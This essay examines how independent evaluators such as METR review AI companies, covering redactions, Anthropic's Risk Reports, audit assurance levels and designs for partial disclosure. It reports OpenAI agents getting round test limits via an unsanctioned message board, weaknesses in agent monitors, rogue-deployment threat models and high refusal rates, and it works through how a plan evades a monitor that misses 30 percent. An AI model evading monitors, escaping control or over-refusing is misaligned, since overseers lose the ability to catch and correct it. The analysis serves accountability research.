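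At least one of Anthropic's agreements was more restrictive than the company's description. A week later METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In the Risk Report, Anthropic argues that the dangers from its models are acceptably low. METR's review disclosed that Anthropic had held the right to veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and METR changed no conclusions before publication. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements, and expected later projects to have different terms.

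A veto can matter even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator who knows about it may soften a criticism, and readers would never find out. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since METR called the Risk Report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

New evaluators may be in a weaker position. Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September. Anthropic is paying it, and conceded in the same announcement that the arrangement should not work this way, according to The Next Web. If Anthropic's right to approve reports by new firms covers Accenture too, it will both pay the evaluator and approve its reports.

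### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, which comes to roughly 27 person-weeks. A full WANO team spends 36 to 50 person-weeks at a single power station. METR's question was narrower, but Anthropic's research is much harder to measure than a power station.

The team interviewed staff about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies let it use their models for free. Anthropic had invited the evaluators in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

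METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing the research. If AI makes AI research much faster, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

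The main measurement that METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

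The measurement depends heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once with no lasting change in its rate. The internal models' scores make that hard to believe. A company that chose not to publish such scores could therefore speed up considerably without outsiders noticing.

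### Who chose the redactions, and what they covered

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR used that right at the top of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods are getting), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

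Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a rival that knew where Anthropic's research was stuck could avoid the same dead ends, and a forecast of what the next model can do would show which methods still had room to improve. But Anthropic made the final decision, and nobody outside the company could test its reasons. METR had trouble describing some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

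This has little to do with the candour argument. The interviews may have contained admissions, but most of the material METR lists is measurements and estimates, which exist whether or not anyone feels able to speak openly. Defending these redactions by analogy with INPO would therefore be a mistake.

The amount a company removes seems to depend on how close the review gets to its research methods.

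| METR's review | What METR worked from | What the company removed | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Included the model's written reasoning and a checklist of assurances | Details of the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, some context about an interim report | None on METR's conclusions (Sato) |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, section on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Nothing | METR could report all its conclusions (Jurkovic and colleagues) |
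| AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | They must rely on METR's judgement (Bot Mutiny) |

Lucas Sato of METR gave the list for GPT-5 in reply to a question on the forum LessWrong. Evaluators can usually describe how a model behaved in a test without revealing how the company trained it. In November, however, the subject was the company's methods and rate of progress, so the evidence about the danger consisted largely of trade secrets. In October, one of Reuters' sources had said that this overlap caused arguments and redactions.

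Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the investigation. That is a reasonable view of a single report, since a company with no duty to admit evaluators can refuse them, and the public learned a good deal from METR that it would not have learned from Anthropic. But the same reasoning would justify almost any redaction by a company that could credibly threaten to keep evaluators out.

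### What readers have to take on trust

METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The secret evidence can't have settled how fast Anthropic is moving, because METR's overall range for the speed-up, from 1.3 to 3, is about as wide as the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that it got from the benchmark scores alone. That evidence probably mattered more for why the acceleration is happening and whether it will continue, since bottlenecks and forecasts bear on those questions. Readers can do little to check METR's guess that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration.

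METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but the redactions keep them from seeing it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment endorsed the estimate of about two, which implies that some did not.

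Outsiders do have some reason to trust METR. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence was strong enough to change some well-informed minds. METR has also criticised Anthropic publicly before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February Risk Report and found that the evidence in it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, mostly because of other evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests of the model.

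METR admits that its independence is limited, and warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. INPO teams don't face a similar risk because a plant's owner can't easily choose a different institute, but Anthropic can replace METR with an evaluator that complains less. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is already working with Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and is talking to several other organisations. Having several evaluators could make reviews better, but it could also let Anthropic give the most sensitive work to whichever one is easiest to deal with.

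Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had made a more general objection before the assessment came out. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk about auditing AI safety, because companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report alignment test results, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

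This is a strong argument. INPO has spent decades working out and writing down what a good plant looks like, so its grades mean something to a chief executive who has never seen the reviewers' notes. AI evaluators are still developing their measures as they apply them, and other researchers can only improve those measures if they see how they performed on real data. Cotra's argument applies less to whether a company kept a specific promise, such as limiting the computing power it uses for a certain kind of research, because an auditor could check that against records.

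Anthropic stopped METR from making a check of that kind. The project plan had included an examination of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Readers can see redactions, but they learn of an abandoned check only if the evaluator tells them. METR disclosed this one, so readers know that its report contains no finding on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety.

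### What Anthropic's public Risk Report left out

METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and could compare it with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

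The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would have thought Anthropic was some way short of doubling its speed, when Anthropic thought it might already have passed that point. The omitted uncertainty does not look like a trade secret, since a rival could hardly build a better model by knowing that Anthropic was unsure whether its speed-up was slightly above or slightly below 2.

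The difference mattered for Anthropic's own rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the longer assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's reports may have hastened the announcement, though Anthropic was about to sell shares and had other reasons to be careful about what it disclosed.

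The October review found a similar gap in a different section. The private version included examples, missing from the public one, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. That is much less comforting, because Anthropic keeps making the models more capable.

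In both cases the private version was more worrying than the public one. Two sections of one company's report do not establish an industry-wide pattern, and Anthropic let METR publish the unflattering comparison both times. But a company that writes its own public summary will often have to decide whether to include a doubt, and it has an obvious reason to leave it out. Anthropic could have corrected the wording of the August report simply by adding its own caveat.

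A document can also depend on hidden evidence without containing any redactions. According to METR's updated review of the February Risk Report, Anthropic had made no redactions there that it asked METR to comment on. The Risk Report still relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders could not see. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Counting redactions would therefore be a poor way to compare companies' openness.

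### The request from the House of Commons

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted version of METR's assessment. Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted details, writing that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Anthropic regards this as a trade-off that it continues to assess.

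In the reply, White called METR's findings serious, said that Anthropic broadly agreed with them, and pointed to Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic is thus asking legislators to act on an estimate while withholding evidence that would help them decide how urgently to act.

Byrne wrote back the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December, a deadline that has not yet passed. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of print but argued that this did not prevent Anthropic from showing them to a parliamentary committee in private. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

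Byrne has the stronger argument so far, because White's reason for refusing applies to publication and not to a private reading. The NRC's inspectors have read INPO's evaluations for decades without taking copies. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a committee of politicians from several parties is more likely to leak than METR, which has rules and codenames for such material. It could also doubt that the committee's members would learn much from data that METR's own specialists found hard to interpret, though the members could ask an expert to read it for them.

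The criticism about competition is only partly fair. If advanced AI is quickly becoming dangerous, helping other companies catch up would make things worse, and Amodei has argued publicly since September that the industry should slow down. Someone who sincerely believed that would redact the same passages as someone protecting a commercial lead before selling shares. Both motives are probably present, and outsiders can't tell from the redactions which was stronger.

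British legislators may struggle to get further if Anthropic refuses again, because Commons committees can formally demand documents but have little power to enforce a demand against a company based abroad. The US Congress is in a better position. Mowshowitz has urged it to look at the full report and subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

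Some outside testing causes no such dispute. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had already run their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic also judged that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as the Claude models or better. That finding is more believable than most because it came from a competitor with a commercial interest in finding fault.

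The exercise needed little secrecy because neither company had to let the other into its offices. The testers sent questions to finished products, much as a customer would, and never saw how the other company had trained them. They therefore could not have found out whether AI was speeding up the other company's research, or how well that company monitored the models it used internally. The models were already on sale, so the findings came too late to affect the decision to release them.

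Researchers at both companies told TechCrunch afterwards that they would like to do more of this. But competition was already making cooperation harder. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety tests. Deeper mutual reviews, of the kind INPO organises, would require the two companies to trust each other with much more.

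### Whether anyone acts on the findings

People who argue over publication assume that publishing a finding has some effect. Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to check this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports on advanced AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse results about an identifiable model or company that could indicate a safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

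They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86 percent, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding.

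This definition is demanding, so the 86 percent is closer to an upper limit on how often companies ignored a finding than an estimate. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or without crediting whoever found it, would look the same as one that did nothing. Companies sometimes have a good reason to be quiet, since describing a repair to a model's safeguards can show attackers where the weak point was. But most could probably have said more than they did. A company that has acted on nearly every finding could easily improve its reputation by publishing a list of what it did.

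The study also gives reason to doubt that publicity alone will make AI companies fix problems. Restaurants in Los Angeles cleaned up because customers could see a grade in the window and go elsewhere. Few people would switch AI models because of a finding in a technical report, even if they heard about it. Governments did not put much pressure on the companies either. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one of the 40 involved binding action.

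INPO's reviewers get a written answer to each finding, and a team later returns to check the repairs. AI evaluators mostly have no right to a reply or a second visit, whether or not they can publish. Casper and colleagues recommend formal rules for access, response and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as energy, transport and finance.

In a recent three-week review at OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal AI agents as of 21 July. They were able to publish that the vulnerabilities existed. OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting the system it actually uses, but METR has not verified this.

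## Partial-disclosure designs for AI reviews

How much outsiders learn from a review of an AI company currently depends on the company's contract with its reviewer. Disclosure rules that everyone knew in advance would leave less to negotiate. People have proposed or tried several such rules, and a hypothetical finding helps show how they differ.

Suppose evaluators inside an AI company test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They plant 1,000 rule-breaking actions, such as an agent opening files it has no permission to read, and the system flags 700. It misses 30 percent, with a sampling error of about three percentage points. The evaluators knew what to test because an engineer told them the team had switched off some checks to save money.

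Publishing the 30 percent figure would embarrass the company. A list of the kinds of action that go unnoticed could help an attacker, or a future model that came across it in its training data. The engineer's account could get the engineer fired. A good design would treat these three pieces of information differently.

The figure is also less informative without the list. If the system missed 30 percent of rule-breaking actions at random, a model whose plan needed three of them would complete all three undetected only about 3 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the system always missed the kind of action the plan needed, the model would go undetected every time.

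### A public verdict with private evidence

In this design the reviewer sees the evidence and publishes an attestation, a short signed statement of whether the company met a stated criterion. Anthropic defends a looser version, in which evaluators see its confidential safety information and publish their conclusions. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports work roughly this way. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but says some of its safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

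*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which tell readers how thorough the investigation behind a verdict was. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits, but they also know better than most people what kind of access is practical. The paper stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain.

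| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | Example of a verdict | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system from the outside, some documents, key staff | Three weeks of testing found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Undisclosed systems; practice that differs from the documents |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internals, logs, computing records, staff in several departments | The company followed its own release rules, and its test results held up | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
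| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to an agreed limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

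Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon. They concede that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. They suggest AAL-4 for checking an agreement between the United States and China, so for now a rival state has little reason to believe any of these verdicts.

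An AAL-1 audit would probably miss the invented finding, because auditors would test one product and mostly take the company's word about everything else. An AAL-2 audit would have a good chance of catching it. What the public learned would depend on the criterion. If the standard required monitoring to catch two-thirds of rule-breaking actions, the company would pass with 70 percent, and the attestation would sound like good news. The criterion, including its numerical threshold, therefore needs to be public.

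Brundage and colleagues also want verdicts to lapse when something important changes. This is important for monitoring because a new model might break rules in ways the old monitoring system was not designed to detect.

They also suggest that the company could write the public summary and the auditor could attest that it is fair. That might have improved Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company told the public that its speed-up from AI was below a factor of 2 but left out its doubts. An auditor would have had to decide whether that statement was fair without the doubts.

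### Full reports for officials, redacted ones for the public

In this design, the reviewer writes one full report and the company marks what it wants to keep from the public. Officials receive the whole text, and everyone else gets it without the marked passages. Brundage and colleagues propose a version in which the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators read everything. Other employees and relevant government bodies would get a lightly redacted copy, and outsiders would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions.

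The EU's code of practice is the closest existing arrangement, though most of the documents the AI Office receives are the companies' own. In Britain, Byrne is seeking similar access for a parliamentary committee by asking Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment in confidence. White had already refused a less specific request, so the design probably needs a legal duty to disclose.

For the invented finding, officials would see the figure, the list and the reason for the gap. They could order the company to restore the checks and ask its competitors whether they had switched off the same ones. Officials would need to understand monitoring systems to do this. The UK's AI Security Institute has staff who do and could brief a committee, but it is part of the government that the committee is supposed to scrutinise. The engineer should be anonymous even in the full report, because officials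 can act on the switched-off checks without knowing who mentioned them.

Each extra reader is also another target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed two of its own security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the list of unnoticed actions would probably attack whichever reader had the weakest security. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the report at the company without taking a copy, as NRC staff do with INPO's evaluations.

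### A neutral judge of redactions

A company that redacts its own review will be tempted to remove too much, and a reviewer who wants to be invited back may not object strongly. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending disputes over redactions to arbitration, or to a standards body once one exists.

In one workable procedure, the company would mark each passage it wants withheld and give a reason. The reviewer would accept or contest each mark. An arbitrator would then read the full text on the company's premises and decide, by a fixed date, whether publication would cause the harm claimed and whether a rounded figure or a vaguer description would avoid it. The published report would give the number of disputed passages and the number the arbitrator kept secret. No AI company appears to use an arbitrator like this. American judges do something similar when they privately read a government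 record that somebody has sued to obtain.

For the hypothetical finding, an arbitrator would probably release the 30 percent figure and withhold the list of actions that went unnoticed. If the company argued that even the figure would encourage attackers, its argument would be weak, because an attacker without the list would still expect the system to catch most attempts.

Companies could mark far more than they needed to, hoping the arbitrator would compromise. They could also stop a line of inquiry before the reviewer wrote anything, as Anthropic did when it dropped METR's check on how it divided its computing power. Arbitrators would also be hard to find, because many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in a company they audit, and an arbitrator should probably meet the same standard.

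### Sealed findings with a deadline

A reviewer can give the company a deadline to fix a problem and publish the finding only if the company misses it, as American audit inspectors do with a 12-month limit. Alternatively, the reviewer can publish the finding after a set delay regardless, as the IAEA does after 90 days. Nobody appears to have applied either rule to an AI company.

Brundage and colleagues expect companies to be able to fix problems before an audit report comes out, but they propose no penalty for companies that don't. The review of OpenAI's monitoring by METR and Redwood Research also came close, but the public can't know whether OpenAI's patches worked unless the reviewers retest them.

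Twelve months would be too long for the invented company, which might replace the model several times before the deadline. Ninety days seems more reasonable, since the team could switch the old checks back on within a day and spend the rest of the time improving them. The reviewers would need fresh test actions, because the company could tune its system to catch the original 1,000. They should also count false alarms, because a system could catch every test action by flagging everything, and staff would soon stop reading its warnings.

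A deadline reduces staff's fear by lowering the chance of publication, and a delay reduces it by lowering the damage if publication happens. If a delay halved the damage, the supervisor in the invented pump case would tolerate a 10 percent chance of publication instead of 5 percent.

Reviewers could also publish the number of sealed findings at each company and the share that it fixed before the deadline.

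### Anonymised industry totals

A reviewer who examines several companies in the same way can publish the combined result. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess regularly whether the advanced AI industry "in aggregate" posed a significant near-term risk of loss of control.

The first result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies could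 decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR named the participants, so the result is not quite an anonymised total, but the private reports and industry-wide conclusion follow the same idea. California's anonymised incident totals, due from 2027, will be a purer example.

Suppose the invented company is one of four, and the other three miss 8, 10 and 12 percent of rule-breaking actions. The public would read that the industry misses 15 percent on average, but could not tell from this which company to worry about. The worst company, however, could subtract its own result, see that the others averaged 10 percent, and realise how far behind it was. This could put pressure on its executives, much as INPO's grades do.

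Staff would have little to fear from such a report. But if the worst company left the scheme, the next average would fall from 15 to 10 percent even though no company's monitoring had improved. Reviewers should therefore name the participants and calculate trends only from companies that took part in both years.

### A duty to warn officials

A reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement may discover something too dangerous to keep secret. This design would require a reviewer who found a danger above a defined threshold to tell a named official within, say, 24 hours, despite the agreement. The law would protect both the reviewer and any employee who had helped.

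No law appears to impose this duty on AI reviewers. California requires developers to report certain incidents and protects some of their employees, but these rules do not settle what an outside evaluator should do. In September Dario Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators should "report incidents", but the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) does not specify who should receive the reports. For employees, Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for raising concerns and, at the highest assurance level, rewards for revealing theft or hidden computing power.

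British legislators have been asking about company reporting since several OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, in July. The agents had got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to a minister to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents (House of Commons, 2026). Byrne's committee then suggested asking the companies whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards and evidence that human control might be failing (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). Those categories would cover many events that California's definition excludes because nobody was hurt.

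A 30 percent miss rate would probably not count as a grave danger by itself, but it might if one of the unnoticed actions was copying a model out of the company. The threshold is hard to set because a high one would rarely produce a warning. With a low one, staff would treat evaluators as government inspectors, and the engineer might not mention the switched-off checks. Protection against dismissal would help, but it wouldn't do much to prevent colleagues from getting angry.

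### How the designs compare

The table follows the invented finding through each design used on its own.

| Design | The public learns | A government learns | A rival state learns | Staff would fear | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public verdict | Whether monitoring met a stated criterion | The same | A verdict it has little reason to believe | Colleagues guessing who talked | Get an easy criterion or a lenient reviewer |
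| Full report to officials | Whatever the company leaves in | The figure, the list and the cause | The public version, plus anything it steals | Officials asking who switched off the checks | Keep awkward facts out of the report, or redact heavily |
| Neutral judge | The figure, and how many passages stay secret | The same, unless it also gets the full report | The figure without the list | Little, if staff accounts always stay secret | Mark too much, or end an inquiry early |
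| Sealed finding | Nothing if the company fixes it in time; otherwise the figure | The same, unless reviewers must tell it earlier | The same as the public | Blame if the company misses the deadline | Tune the system to the test |
| Industry total | An average of 15 percent | The same | The same | Almost nothing | Leave the scheme |
| Duty to warn | Usually nothing | Only dangers above the threshold | Nothing, unless officials visibly react | That a conversation could bring in the government | Keep reviewers away from the riskiest systems |

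The designs would work better together. A company could publish the figure next to the criterion, show the list to officials, let an arbitrator settle disputes and face a deadline for repairs. Reviewers would still have to report the worst dangers immediately. These measures would not give a rival state evidence it could check for itself.

### The cryptography disclosure

A recent disclosure shows how difficult it is to tell the public only part of a finding. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography,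 which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. They told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

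Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms.

This confirmation is useful because it comes from a second government, although it is unclear whether British specialists tested the attack themselves or relied on American work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that an attack that can recover a secret key in a few hours is easy to check, because its discoverers can send the code to anyone to run. Smaller improvements to an attack are harder to verify, and may need an expert to judge whether a formal proof covers the right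 claim. The companies could show either kind of result to a few outside cryptographers in confidence.

The companies' behaviour is also evidence. Both are bringing forward the switch to post-quantum cryptography in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Doing so is expensive and disruptive, so they presumably take the weaknesses seriously. The British agency, however, has kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

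The public part of the disclosure went badly. People confused the secret findings with research Anthropic had published on 30 November about a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat, while cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. A US official assured people that nobody was draining their bank accounts. The companies explained on 5 December that the two sets of findings were unrelated. They could probably have said so on 2 December, since that would have revealed little about the weaknesses.

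In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, blames the confusion on a lack of solid information. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have promised secrecy, which left outsiders to guess. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-regarded cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA's guidance flagged that the discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Foreign codebreakers can read the same guidance and draw the same conclusion, whether or not it is right.

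Some of this leakage is unavoidable when many people have to carry out the repair, because they can't replace an encryption method without knowing which one it is. Leakage is easier to limit in the hypothetical monitoring problem, because only the company needs the list of unnoticed actions to fix the problem.

The cryptography case is also a poor test of whether AI companies would admit their own failings. Anthropic and OpenAI had little to be embarrassed about, because the weaknesses were already in the mathematics, nobody at either company had made a mistake, and finding them was an impressive achievement for the models. Secrecy here protects internet users from attackers, whereas INPO's secrecy protects people who admit mistakes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the company publicly described its attacks on two other algorithms in July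 because no system in real use was at risk. A company might report discoveries like these promptly and still hide that its monitoring misses 30 percent of a model's rule-breaking.

Exact discovery timelines are one of the things the companies withheld that does resemble an admission. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but without the timelines outsiders cannot tell whether that means days or months. Precise dates might reveal something about how fast the unreleased models are improving, but an arbitrator could check them and publish only whether the delay was longer than, say, two weeks.

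### Grades that become advertisements

A company that passes a review will advertise the result, and customers may read more into it than the reviewer intended. An AAL-1 verdict on one chatbot could easily become a claim that the whole company is safe. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and warn that rigid standards could turn audits into box-ticking, while loose ones would let companies shop for a favourable opinion.

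Under the proposed protections, every report should state its scope and assurance level. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for auditors, and an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason. These rules are sensible, but they depend heavily on an oversight body that does not exist yet.

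Letting AI companies advertise good reviews is fine as long as they must also publish bad ones. Los Angeles restaurants cleaned up because they could put an A for hygiene in the window and had to display a C as well. AI companies that can choose what to publish may show only their good grades. If a bad monitoring system has a 20 percent chance of passing any one review by luck, a company that commissions five independent reviews has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one pass to advertise. To prevent this, companies should have to announce each review before it starts and publish the verdict whatever it is.

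Gyges objects more fundamentally that METR is too close to Anthropic for its verdicts to serve as a check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR understaffed, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

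Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything, but METR can still tell people things they did not know, and it has published several criticisms that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. When reviewers are friends with the people they review, readers should be more sceptical of their praise than of their criticism, particularly when the evidence is secret.

### Officials who are too close to the companies

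Several of the designs rely on officials to act on what they read, but officials may want jobs in the industry later, or be reluctant to damage companies that their government is trying to attract.

A similar conflict arose recently in Britain, though at a research funder rather than a regulator. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it related to AI. According to McDonald (2026), the minister responsible, officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to take a job at Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could stay on as chair, judging the conflict manageable if he kept out of decisions that might benefit the company. The appointment became public on 2 September, and Onwurah questioned the arrangement two days later. Clifford resigned from ARIA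 on 6 September because he did not want the new job to distract from the agency's work. McDonald nevertheless agreed that he would remain as chair until 6 November, under further restrictions, to allow an orderly handover.

Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove members of the oversight body's board, and would draw many of those members from outside the AI and auditing industries. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and AI companies. Those rules would make capture by one company or government less likely, but would also shrink an already small pool of experts.

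Governments can also have their own reasons to keep a finding secret. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the cryptographic weaknesses and was exploiting them. No public evidence shows that it was, and only people with access to classified information could say. Soghoian adds that the US process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws leans towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Findings like these should therefore not go only to an agency that breaks codes.

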